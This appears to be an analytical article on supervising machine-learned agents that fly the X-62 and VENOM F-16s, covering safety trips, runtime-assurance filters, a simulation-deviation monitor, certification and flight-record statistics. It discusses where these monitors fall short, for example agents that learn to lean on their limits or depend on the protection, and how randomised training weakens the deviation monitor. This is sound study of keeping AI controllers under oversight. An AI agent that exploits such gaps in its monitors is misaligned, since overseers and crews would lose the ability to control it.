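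The backup also assumes that the aircraft is upright. This was not a problem in the September tests, but it puts inverted flight outside what the standard calls the coverage of this version of Guardrails, so the guarantee does not apply there. Auto-GCAS, by contrast, can start a recovery when the aircraft is inverted.

### A human in place of the agent

The developers present Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI controllers, but in the flights it supervised only a human. The theory gives some reason to expect the result to carry over to AI controllers, because the proof hardly depends on who gives the commands. A pilot told to break the limits may also be a harsher test than an agent trained to respect them.

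An agent could still be harder to supervise than a human pilot. It can reverse its commands many times a second, faster than any pilot moves a stick, and the flights do not show how the filter would cope with that. If engineers trained it with the filter running, it might learn to push against the limits all the time, and the bouncing in the September flights occurred at those limits. The crew also could not tell it to stop pushing, though they could disconnect it.

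The agents that had flown the X-62 in dogfights would also have needed a different version of the filter. Secretary Kendall's flight reached 5 g, above the 4 g cap, and close-range fighting can involve rolling inverted, which the backup turn does not allow for. The September version had no information about other aircraft. The developers list midair collision avoidance as future work, which would need a backup that flies an evasive manoeuvre and a safety function that includes the distance to the other aircraft.

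## Missile evasion, live-sensor intercepts and the Eglin F-16s

Learned agents flew the X-62 again in the fall of 2025, a year after the Guardrails tests, and this time they had to evade missiles. In April 2026 an agent flew using live sensor data instead of simulated target data, and the Test Pilot School tested another company's software together with new safety rules. By July an agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Nobody has publicly described an equivalent of the X-62's safety trips for that aircraft.

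### Dodging a simulated missile

The missile project, HAVE REMY, is named after the rat who steers a cook's movements in the film *Ratatouille*. Graduating students at the Test Pilot School ran it with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division. Aerospace America reports that the company built dozens of agents, moved the best from simple to realistic simulators, and picked at least five for about half a dozen flights.

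The missile was simulated. A two-person crew took off, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent flew until it dodged the missile, was hit, or exceeded the safety parameters, and then the crew took the aircraft back. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight. That is one every five minutes if the flights were as long as those of December 2022.

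There was no actual missile in the flights, although Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the onboard AI "detected" one. OJ Sanchez, the head of Skunk Works, told reporters that when the warning came in, the pilot "didn't have to do anything". Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* likens the idea to Auto-GCAS. However, the crew had handed over the aircraft before each run, so the flights did not test whether such a system could decide when to take over from a pilot.

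Lockheed Martin describes the manoeuvring as "at the limits of the VISTA flight-envelope". Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that the agents mostly did what pilots expected, such as weaving, or rolling 180 degrees and pulling. The second of these uses up a lot of height. An aircraft that rolls inverted from level flight and pulls a constant *n* g until it is level again, at constant speed *V*, loses

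Δ*h* = (*V*²/*g*) · ln((*n* + 1)/(*n* − 1)).

A downward half-loop at 200 metres a second and 5 g takes about 5,400 feet. If a safety trip disconnected the agent when the nose was pointing straight down, the safety pilot would have to finish the pull himself, which would take about 3,000 feet, plus 650 for each second before he started. The trips don't check height above the ground, so the protection against hitting it came from the starting altitude, the agent's training and the pilot.

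Wu's list of ways a run could end shows that the team was prepared for agents to exceed a safety limit. Neither he nor Lockheed Martin has said whether any agent did, or whether the trips, the pilot or some other software would have ended the run.

One manoeuvre surprised the crew. James Wang, the flight test engineer in the front seat, recalled that to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, so that the crew floated in their seats as the jet flew a wide outside turn and then dived. With invented numbers, at 60 degrees of right bank and −1 g, the wings push the aircraft left with 0.87 g. They also push it down, which together with gravity gives a downward acceleration of 1.5 g. After five seconds the aircraft is about 600 feet lower and descending at 240 feet a second. An ordinary left turn with the same sideways force needs only 41 degrees of bank and 1.3 g, and loses no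 height.

A push of −1 g is well inside the −2.44 g limit that VISTA had in 2001, so a trip would not have stopped it. The push may have been a good way to dodge the missile or a quirk of training. Either way, it makes the safety pilot's job harder, because he can't treat an odd manoeuvre as a sign that the agent has failed. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating". This is a small example of a hazard in the Have Leash analysis, that an agent can keep the aircraft within its limits and still wear down the people aboard. Sanchez said an uncrewed aircraft could use the same evasion software. That would remove the problem of sickness, but also the option of having someone aboard take over.

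### Comparing the agent with its simulation

Lockheed Martin says it trained the agents in billions of simulated missions. The team deliberately simplified and randomised the simulations, a method called domain randomisation. An engineer might vary the aircraft's weight, thrust or response delay so that the agent learns to handle a range of aircraft. Wang said the hope is that the real aircraft falls within that range.

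The students also gave feedback on "novel AI monitoring algorithms" that show how closely an agent's behaviour in flight reproduces its behaviour in simulation. The company has not published the algorithms, but a simple version is easy to describe. Before a test point, engineers run the agent a thousand times in the simulator from the planned starting conditions, and record the average and the spread of quantities such as heading or height at each moment. During the flight, the monitor calculates

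*z* = |*x*<sub>flight</sub> − *x*<sub>average</sub>| / *s*,

where *x* is the quantity being compared and *s* is its spread (the standard deviation) in simulation.

Suppose that four seconds into a dodge the simulated aircraft has turned 60 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and the real one has turned only 44. Then *z* is 4. A 44-degree turn is fine in itself and would not break any of the more than 200 limits. But the simulator would hardly ever produce it, so something must be different in the real flight. The real jet may be slower to respond, or the missile's position may be reaching the agent late. The simulated runs, which make up nearly all the evidence about the agent, are then a poor guide to what it will do next.

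This comparison can also give a warning before any limit is near, which helps most when an agent is close to the limits anyway. Unlike the trips, which work the same way whatever agent is flying, it needs new simulated runs for every agent and every retraining. It would also miss any bad habit the agent already had in the simulator. If the agent that banked right and pushed had done the same there, its *z* would have been low.

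Domain randomisation also weakens the comparison. Training and testing an agent over a wider range of simulated aircraft should make it more robust, but it also widens the spread. With a spread of 8 degrees instead of 4, the 44-degree turn has a *z* of only 2, which would occur by chance about one time in 20.

There is no public sign that the monitor could disconnect an agent. It was probably a diagnostic tool, and the trips and the crew still protected the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's claim that the project proved agents can be "safely monitored, understood, and controlled in real time" is therefore stronger than its evidence. The company reports "robust" transfer from simulation to flight but gives no measurements. Wu and Wang, both Air Force officers, agree that the agents made the transition, though they were judging their own project. They also stressed that the project did not test whether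 agents could escape every missile, since some scenarios were impossible to survive.

The company says its engineers could recreate the agents' flight behaviour in simulation and send corrected versions to the aircraft within hours. When the results came out, The Aviationist noted that it was unclear whether the team had updated the agents this way between flights or had transferred them from simulator to aircraft only once. If the team kept changing the agents, few of the 100 test points describe the same version.

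### Steering by a live infrared sensor

In the dogfights of 2022 to 2024, the agents received their opponent's position and speed directly. During HAVE HEAT in April 2026, an agent had to rely on a sensor on its own aircraft. The X-62 carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds and tracks aircraft by their heat, and the target was a real T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, in which the agent flew the X-62 into "a tactical intercept position". The Air Force Test Center confirms that an agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target, but gives no count.

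Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful and says its AI can "reliably" go from sensor data to action aboard "an operational combat aircraft". The X-62, however, is a research aircraft. The company also does not say how many intercepts the agent attempted. Even if it attempted exactly 27, all successful, and they were a fair sample, the true failure rate could be as high as one in ten at 95 per cent confidence.

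An infrared sensor emits no signal, so it cannot time an echo as a radar does. It measures the target's direction well and its distance poorly or not at all. Software can calculate the distance from changes in direction, but only if the chasing aircraft manoeuvres. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, a second target twice as far away with twice the relative velocity would always lie in the same direction as the first. The software could not distinguish the two from direction alone until the chaser turned or changed speed.

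Errors in estimated distance matter because the safe closing speed depends on distance. Under a ten-second version of Shield AI's closing-speed rule, an agent that estimates the target is 6,000 feet away may close at 600 feet a second. If the target is actually 4,000 feet away, fewer than seven seconds remain. The target's direction alone does not reveal the danger, because it stays constant on a collision course and may also stay constant in a normal intercept.

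The sensor can introduce other errors. The pod could lose the target against cloud or lock onto another heat source. If it were mounted one degree out of line, it would place a target five nautical miles away about 530 feet from its true position. *AI 파일럿, 스스로 전투기 몰아 적기 잡았다*, an article in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, reports that sunlight and cloud made the data noisier than in simulation. That is plausible, but the article names no source. Lockheed Martin describes the sensor feeds as classified, so outsiders are unlikely to see how large the errors were.

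The safety trips do not seem to depend on the pod, because every limit that Hobbs and colleagues list for them concerns the X-62's own motion and controls, which other instruments measure. The trips would still take control from an agent chasing a false target if it exceeded one of those limits. But they would not stop a gentle turn toward the T-38, so the pilots in both aircraft had to prevent a collision, as in the dogfights. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has said whether the T-38 also reported its position by radio, which would have let the crews check the pod's track.

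A live sensor also has a safety advantage, because it does not rely on the other aircraft to report its position. It would still not catch every bad report. In the Have Leash example of a wrongly set clock, a wingman directly behind his leader would see the leader in the same direction at 200 feet as at 500, so the direction would not reveal the error.

### Another company's agent and "enhanced safety rules"

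The school flew HAVE HOLIDAYS in the same month. According to the Air Force Test Center, the work included putting a third-party autonomous agent on the X-62, testing "enhanced safety rules", and adding processing chips for sensor data. The agent came from a company other than the prime contractor. The Air Force has not named that company or said whether the agent was machine-learned, so it could have been conventional software.

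The rules were meant to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking "user-established operational limits". That wording suggests limits that an operator sets for a mission, such as an altitude band or a boundary on the map, rather than the fixed limits on angles and loads that the trips already check. The Air Force has not published the rules or said whether software corrected the agent's commands as Guardrails does, disconnected the agent, or only instructed it to comply. An instruction would be a much weaker safeguard than the other two, because it depends on the agent following it.

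DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the third-party agent was there to evaluate the safety constraints. If so, HAVE HOLIDAYS may have been the first time that such rules restrained an autonomous agent flying the X-62. However, the Air Force lists the agent and the rules as separate work and does not connect them. An Air Force Test Center photograph shows a two-person crew after a HAVE HOLIDAYS mission on 29 April, so at least one flight took place, but it does not show what controlled the aircraft. Whether the rules kept a learned agent within its limits in flight remains an open question.

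It also matters which computer runs the rules. The Air Force describes the agent, the rules and the chips as parts of one effort to add modules to the X-62's open mission computer, which accepts software from different suppliers. If the agent and the rules share that computer, one fault could disable the rules and corrupt the agent's commands at the same time. Isolating the programs from each other can reduce this risk. The trips would still act on the aircraft's own limits, but they would not replace a lost altitude floor or map boundary.

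The Air Force said it ran HAVE HOLIDAYS mainly to reduce the risk of integrating new equipment before the larger upgrade that followed. It finished ground testing for both April campaigns within three months.

### The Mission Systems Upgrade

That upgrade, which the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center is paying for, will add RTX's PhantomStrike radar, more computing power and modern data links. The radar would measure distance directly, filling the main gap in an infrared pod's data. If the agent and a future collision monitor both relied on that radar, a false track would mislead both. The safest design would probably have the monitor check the radar against the infrared pod and the positions that other aircraft report.

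The data links will let agents on several aircraft work together. According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, the X-62 is to serve as a sandbox for developing autonomy, while a second program tests that autonomy in operational conditions. The Air Force calls the second program VENOM, for Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model.

### The Eglin F-16s

VENOM began under ACE, the dogfighting program. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) reports that the Air Force is modifying six F-16Cs. The first three reached Eglin in April 2024 and the last arrived a year later. King wrote in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that a modified jet might be ready for testing within 18 months of the first arrivals, or by October 2025. According to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted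 flights, autonomy tests*, flights to check that the modified jets worked safely with the new equipment began in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one of the jets in July.

The equipment, called the VENOM Autonomy Kit, connects to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the F-16's core software, and the pilot flips a switch to choose between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). An automatic throttle lets the agent set the thrust. The Air Force calls the pilot's role "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the pilot watches the agent and can start or stop it at any time but does not approve each action.

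| | X-62A | VENOM F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard | Usually a safety pilot and an engineer | One pilot, since the F-16C has a single seat |
| Who or what disconnects the agent | The safety pilot, or an automatic trip | The pilot, with a switch |
| Protection of the airframe | Trips set inside the F-16's own limits | Limits on the agent's commands, which engineers planned to check in an F-16 simulator |
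| Use before the first agent flight | More than 20 years | About a month of flights |

King's April 2025 account describes the closest thing to a replacement for the trips. Major Trent McMullen, who led advanced projects at Eglin's 40th Flight Test Squadron, said engineers would confirm that the agent's commands "cannot break the aircraft or pilot". They would use an F-16 simulator to show that no command from the agent could take the aircraft outside its flight envelope. This sounds more like the load-factor clamp in Guardrails than a trip. If so, an agent that kept making bad but permitted commands would stay in control until the pilot switched it off.

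The F-16's flight control computer probably provides part of the clamp, because it already limits how hard a human can pull and DARPA says the kit left the core software alone. But it lets a human pull up to 9 g, while VISTA's limit in 2001 was 6.8 g. A lower limit matters more on the VENOM jets than on the X-62 because the only person aboard is also the only one who can stop the agent, and he could not use the switch if the agent made him pass out. McMullen's team planned to examine how to keep hard manoeuvres within the pilot's physical limits, but the Air Force has not announced the load factor it chose.

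The clamp does not protect against the ground or other aircraft either. Some F-16 versions have Auto-GCAS. If the VENOM jets are among them, it may still work, since the kit left the core software unchanged. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has confirmed this or said whether Auto-GCAS could override an agent as it overrides a pilot.

DARPA says the switch "ensures a safe, reliable environment" for these tests. It lets the pilot respond quickly, but only to dangers he notices in time. The X-62's safety trips cover the cases in which he can't react fast enough, but the public evidence doesn't show that the VENOM jets have an equivalent.

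The Air Force and DARPA report successful flights and no problems. The headline of Trimble's *Debrief* article in Aviation Week, on agents learning to fly intercepts at Eglin, mentions "new problems", but no official account describes any. There may have been few to report in the first weeks of flying, when test teams usually keep to simple manoeuvres. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the former Test Pilot School commandant who managed the program for DARPA until July, was more cautious in the announcement, saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far to trust it.

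DARPA's next step is Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, a program in which several VENOM jets will fly together and fight beyond visual range. Each pilot will have to watch his own agent while it reacts to aircraft too far away to see. In the Have Leash plan, the view from the cockpit was the only check on position that did not rely on the agent's data. Beyond visual range, the pilot can't check the opponent's position by eye and has to judge the agent's decisions from displays that may use the same sensors as the agent.

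## How far the Auto-GCAS precedent carries over

Learned agents are moving to aircraft without the X-62's safety trips. The Air Force also wants autonomous drones that fight beside crewed jets, and Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that their production could start before the end of the decade. Someone will have to argue that an automatic override can keep such aircraft safe, and officials and researchers often cite Auto-GCAS as an example.

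In their tutorial, right after describing the unconscious student over Arizona, Hobbs and colleagues write that "the same concept" is gaining attention for autonomous controllers. They call runtime assurance a "near-term certification path" for such controllers. When Colonel Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, briefed reporters on the dogfights, he cited Auto-GCAS as an example of autonomy that can "augment" what people do without necessarily replacing them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* introduces its filter through the example of ground-collision avoidance and states that the same principle can supervise both human pilots and flight controllers whose safety is hard to verify.

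None of them states the whole argument, but it is easy to assemble and, in its strongest form, good. A fighter pilot has trained for years, usually knows better than any monitor why he is flying low, and may die if the machine gets it wrong. Pilots resisted Auto-GCAS, but the Air Force gave it authority to override them anyway, and most came to accept it. A learned agent has neither a pilot's years of service nor a life at risk, so people who accepted an override on a pilot should accept one on software more readily. The engineering supports the same conclusion, because the condition for a safe recovery depends on the aircraft and the ground, whoever is flying.

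The two systems differ in most of the respects that matter to that argument.

| | Auto-GCAS on an F-16 | Safety trips on the X-62 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what it supervises | A trained human pilot | A learned agent |
| Hazards covered | Hitting the ground | Excessive speed, angles, loads and control movements of the aircraft itself |
| Intervention | Rolls upright and pulls up at 5 g | Disconnects the agent and steadies the aircraft |
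| Does a human have to finish the recovery? | No | Yes |
| How often it acts | 11 F-16 saves in eight years, and three nuisance activations in 1,000 hours at one squadron | No published count |
| Exposure | Most of every flight by the equipped fleet since 2014 | Roughly 60 flights with agents by April 2026, adding up the published figures |
| Approval | Cleared for squadron service | Cleared for individual test campaigns |
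| Machine learning | None | In the agent, but not in the trips |

### What the Air Force already trusted

The Air Force was already content to fly the F-16 without Auto-GCAS. If the system had never worked but had done no harm, F-16 pilots would have been as safe as they were in 2013. The AI agents have no such record. They are allowed to fly because of the trips and the safety pilot, so if that protection failed, the crew would be left with a controller that nobody has shown to be safe by itself.

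Pilots came to trust the Auto-GCAS override, accepting a roll and pull-up that resembled their own training. ACE set out to build trust in the AI agent itself. A pilot could rely completely on the safety trips and still consider the agent dangerous, just as a driving instructor relies on the second brake pedal and not on the pupil.

The requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list for Auto-GCAS rely heavily on a competent pilot, who can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off and choose a lower level of protection. Nobody would give a learned agent those powers. If a sensor that Auto-GCAS needs has failed, the system disengages and leaves the pilot to fly. A learned agent would instead have to give up control whenever the monitor can't check it.

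The X-62 is a better precedent for this reversed arrangement. For more than twenty years, its safety trips have let students and engineers fly control laws that were not yet trusted. But those flights carried a safety pilot, and they were tests, not squadron service.

### An agent that leans on the limit

A competent pilot seldom needs saving, and this makes the job of Auto-GCAS much easier. Let *d* be the number of times per flight hour that only the backup can prevent an accident, and *q* the probability that the backup fails when needed. The accident rate from that hazard is then roughly

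*d* × *q*.

If a pilot needed rescue once in 100,000 hours (an invented figure) and the backup missed 2 per cent of the time, in line with the designers' 98 per cent goal, there would be one crash in five million hours. With the same backup, an agent that needed rescue once an hour would crash every 50 hours. To match the pilot's crash rate, the agent's backup could miss no more than once in five million rescues. Showing that by testing would take about 15 million recoveries without a miss, compared with the roughly 2,000 flown in the Auto-GCAS research program.

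Experiments on small simulated tasks suggest that an agent can press against its limits that often. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, some with runtime assurance and some without. They then tested the trained agents with the protection on and then off.

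In a two-dimensional docking task, one group of agents trained with a system of the same type as Auto-GCAS, which simulates its backup manoeuvre and switches to it at the last moment. These agents docked in 92 per cent of attempts with the protection on and 34 per cent with it off. When the researchers subtracted a little reward each time the protection intervened, the gap narrowed to 73 against 46 per cent. In three dimensions, agents trained with that penalty did about equally well with or without the protection, and the pendulum agents never became dependent on it. Whether a particular agent became dependent was partly determined by the random numbers that started its training.

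*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a more extreme case. In one variant of a pendulum experiment, the protection overrode the agent on 80.6 per cent of time steps, so a conventional control law did most of the balancing. A safety record from that system would mostly have reflected the performance of this backup rather than the agent.

These tasks are far simpler than air combat, and the agents in the docking study were tiny networks. One good reply to the arithmetic, for loads and angles, is that a missed trip on the X-62 is not a crash. The trip limits sit inside the F-16's own, which leaves some margin before anything breaks. That reply does not work for the ground or other aircraft, which the trips don't cover.

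Another reply is that engineers can measure *d* and reduce it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest counting activations to compare runtime assurance designs, and the same count would show which agents rely on the protection. A test team could refuse to fly an agent that triggered the protection more than a few times in a thousand simulated hours. An agent gains nothing from a trip, because the trip ends its run, so one that trained with trips and lost reward for them should learn to avoid them. A filter lets the agent carry on, so the agent can come to rely on it. It is unclear from public accounts of ACE whether the teams simulated the trips during training.

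Frequent use also has an advantage if someone is aboard to deal with faults, because faults appear sooner in a protection that acts every day than in one that acts once in a decade.

### The price of stepping in

An unnecessary trip on the X-62 delays the test by a few minutes while the crew set up the run again, but in a fight it could lead to the loss of the aircraft. An aircraft in a level 5 g turn at 200 metres a second turns about 14 degrees every second. If a trip left it flying straight for three seconds, an opponent turning at the same rate would gain about 40 degrees, which might well decide the fight.

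Auto-GCAS had a milder form of this problem, and its designers solved it by having the system act later than an alert pilot would. Hobbs and colleagues note that the tolerable rate of false alarms depends on the consequences of an interruption. Lift doors can reopen at the slightest sign of an obstruction because passengers can nearly always take the stairs. An aircraft in a turning fight has no comparable alternative.

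A filter such as Guardrails would remove most of the disadvantage of intervening, because it would let the manoeuvre continue.

Another reply is that false alarms do less damage when software is flying, because an agent can't lose patience and switch off the safety system. During the development of Auto-GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots do that. The prediction seems to have been too pessimistic, since pilots generally kept trusting the system despite some nuisance activations. The people who send the aircraft out can still lose patience, though. Auto-GCAS has a normal setting and a minimum one, which shrinks the safety buffers for low flying and gives less protection. A commander who chose the equivalent for a drone would be relying more on the agent, which is the part nobody has verified.

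Engineers could measure nuisance activations more directly for an agent than for a pilot. To find out when pilots would pull up, they had to have them fly at the ground. They can copy an agent, unlike a pilot, into a simulator, start it from the exact state in which the protection acted, and see whether it would have turned away by itself, though the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

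### With nobody aboard

For an uncrewed aircraft, Auto-GCAS is a more useful model than the X-62's safety trips because it can recover the aircraft even when the pilot is unconscious. A trip on the X-62 leaves the aircraft steady, but somebody then has to fly it.

The difficulty comes after the recovery, because Auto-GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft's path clears the ground. In the Arizona case, the student was awake by then. On a drone, control would return to the agent that had just flown it toward the ground, and the agent might do so again if the cause remained. A firmer latch, like the X-62's, would keep the backup in control until an operator had assessed the problem.

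A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop while it waits, so the tutorial proposes flying a loiter circle known to be safe. At 200 metres a second and 30 degrees of bank, that circle is about 14 kilometres across. This works well over a test range, at least until fuel runs low, but over defended territory a jet flying in predictable circles is an easy target.

A failed sensor is an even harder problem for a drone. Auto-GCAS falls back on the pilot, as did nearly everything in the Have Leash plan, but a drone with a bad position estimate has no one aboard to look out of the window. A fault that gives the agent bad data may also give the monitor bad data. A ground operator could take over only while the data link worked, and often with displays fed by the same sensors.

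Over an empty range, the Air Force can tolerate a backup that fails more often on a drone than on a crewed aircraft, because a drone crash kills no crew. That argument is weaker over a town or beside a crewed wingman. The standard military severity scale, which Hobbs and Li reproduce, also rates a loss of $10 million or more as "catastrophic", the same category as a death, so the crash of an expensive drone would fall in that category even if nobody was hurt. A commander can knowingly accept that risk, but Auto-GCAS sets no precedent for doing so, because the Air Force never had to decide what crash rate to accept for an F-16 without a pilot.

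### What a clean record can show

Supporters of the agents can also point to their own record, in which no one has reported an accident. How much this proves depends on the number of flights. If the true chance of failure on each flight is *p*, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which that chance equals 5 per cent:

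*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Clean flights | Highest failure rate the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 21 | 13 per cent |
| 60 | 5 per cent |

ACE had made 21 flights by September 2023. Officials have never said how many automatic trips occurred, but even if neither the pilot nor a trip intervened on any flight, 21 flights are too few to rule out an intervention rate as high as one flight in eight. If the flights were as long as those of December 2022, they total about 30 hours, and the highest rate they can't rule out is about one intervention in ten hours. The true rate may be far lower.

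For large *n*, the formula simplifies to about 3/*n*. The civil limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, and showing that a system meets it would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of nonstop flying by a single aircraft. Even a target of one failure in 100,000 hours would require 300,000 failure-free hours.

The formula also assumes that every flight tested the same thing, but the agents kept changing. Four developers supplied them, and the team changed versions between flights and sometimes during a flight. If the developers had shared the 21 flights equally, each would have had about five, and the limit for any one developer's agents would be 45 per cent. For a version that flew once, the limit is 95 per cent, so a single flight provides almost no information.

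Some pooling of flights across versions is justified, because engineers fix faults and check each version in a simulator before it flies, so later versions were probably no worse than earlier ones. But retraining can also spoil a behaviour that used to be good, and the flights were partly meant to test whether the simulator would reliably reveal this.

The trips, by contrast, reportedly stayed the same throughout, so the flights are a record of the trips, safety pilots and test procedures working together. That combination has kept crews safe with agents from several developers. The flights are weaker evidence about the trips alone, because a trip is tested only when it activates, and nobody has published how often that happened.

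### Certification

If flying hours can't justify approval, it has to come from rules about design and evidence. In April 2024 Valpiani told reporters that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Edwards Air Force Base said machine learning had historically been off limits because of high risk and the lack of independent control. The Air Force addresses the lack of independent control with safety pilots on the X-62 who can disengage the agent.

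The written rules are less absolute than Valpiani's remark. Department of the Air Force policy requires every air system to have an airworthiness approval before its first flight. The U.S. Air Force's airworthiness office issued an advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, in late October 2022, about five weeks before the agents' December flights on the X-62 began. According to the office, learned software typically does not meet all the verification expectations in the military airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. The office does not forbid such software, but each program has to negotiate its own path to approval. It tells programs that they may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards, and that they should consult its experts early.

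Runtime assurance is an obvious candidate for the special architecture. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues judge neural-network control "difficult or impossible to certify" under the current handbook. They apply a structured safety argument to a network whose commands pass through a safety filter. Hobbs co-wrote the paper, so the main advocates of runtime assurance as a route to certification belong to a small group. The airworthiness office has not publicly endorsed the idea.

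The public military rules have changed little on this point since 2022. Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a consultancy's list of publicly releasable documents, listed no later title about AI as of February 2026. An Air Force Test Center memorandum, which follows a June 2025 airworthiness instruction, lets the center's delegated engineers release modified aircraft for flight if the modification complies with the handbook. This should speed up ordinary changes, but learned software in a safety-critical role would usually not meet that condition. Another U.S. Air Force bulletin allows a non-standard assessment when the usual one can't reasonably be done. That might suit a learned agent, though no public source documents its use for one.

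The US military published a new edition of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026. According to Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), it separates the checks a program needs before flight testing from those it needs before operations. The X-62 campaigns offer a model for the first group. Auto-GCAS passed the equivalent of both, but with conventional software. The consultancy's short summary mentions no new criteria for machine learning.

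Britain's approach is similar. A Military Aviation Authority notice (MAA, 2025) requires applicants to draw up a review item for the AI and get the regulator's agreement to it. The notice refers applicants to outside guidance, including a joint European and American industry standard that was still in development.

Civil regulators start from a stricter position. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* holds that AI must be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says the main obstacle is that developers must connect what their software does to documented requirements and test each one. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, so nobody writes a requirement for each thing it does.

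The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, has gone furthest toward detailed rules, with proposed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works jointly with them (Level 2). It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which software learns from a body of data. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific branches of aviation. An agent that flies a dogfight while the pilot only watches would seem to go beyond Level 2. Hobbs and Li noted in 2023 that earlier certification roadmaps had also concentrated on supervised and unsupervised learning, and called for research into criteria for reinforcement learning, which was used to train most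 of the X-62's agents.

EASA also told a meeting of civil aviation directors in 2026 that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, so it expects evidence of how developers chose and checked the data. This could weaken a major advantage of runtime assurance, which is that engineers can retrain the agent without repeating the safety proof. A regulator could accept a verified monitor and still ask about the training after each retraining. That would be sensible wherever the monitor doesn't cover every hazard, but the developer would lose much of the speed that the X-62 teams had.

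In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, responds to EASA's proposal by calling "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, and says the label "AI" does not justify a lower level of control or understanding. Auto-GCAS would meet that standard because any pilot can follow a roll to wings level and a pull, but a learned agent would not, however good the monitor above it was.
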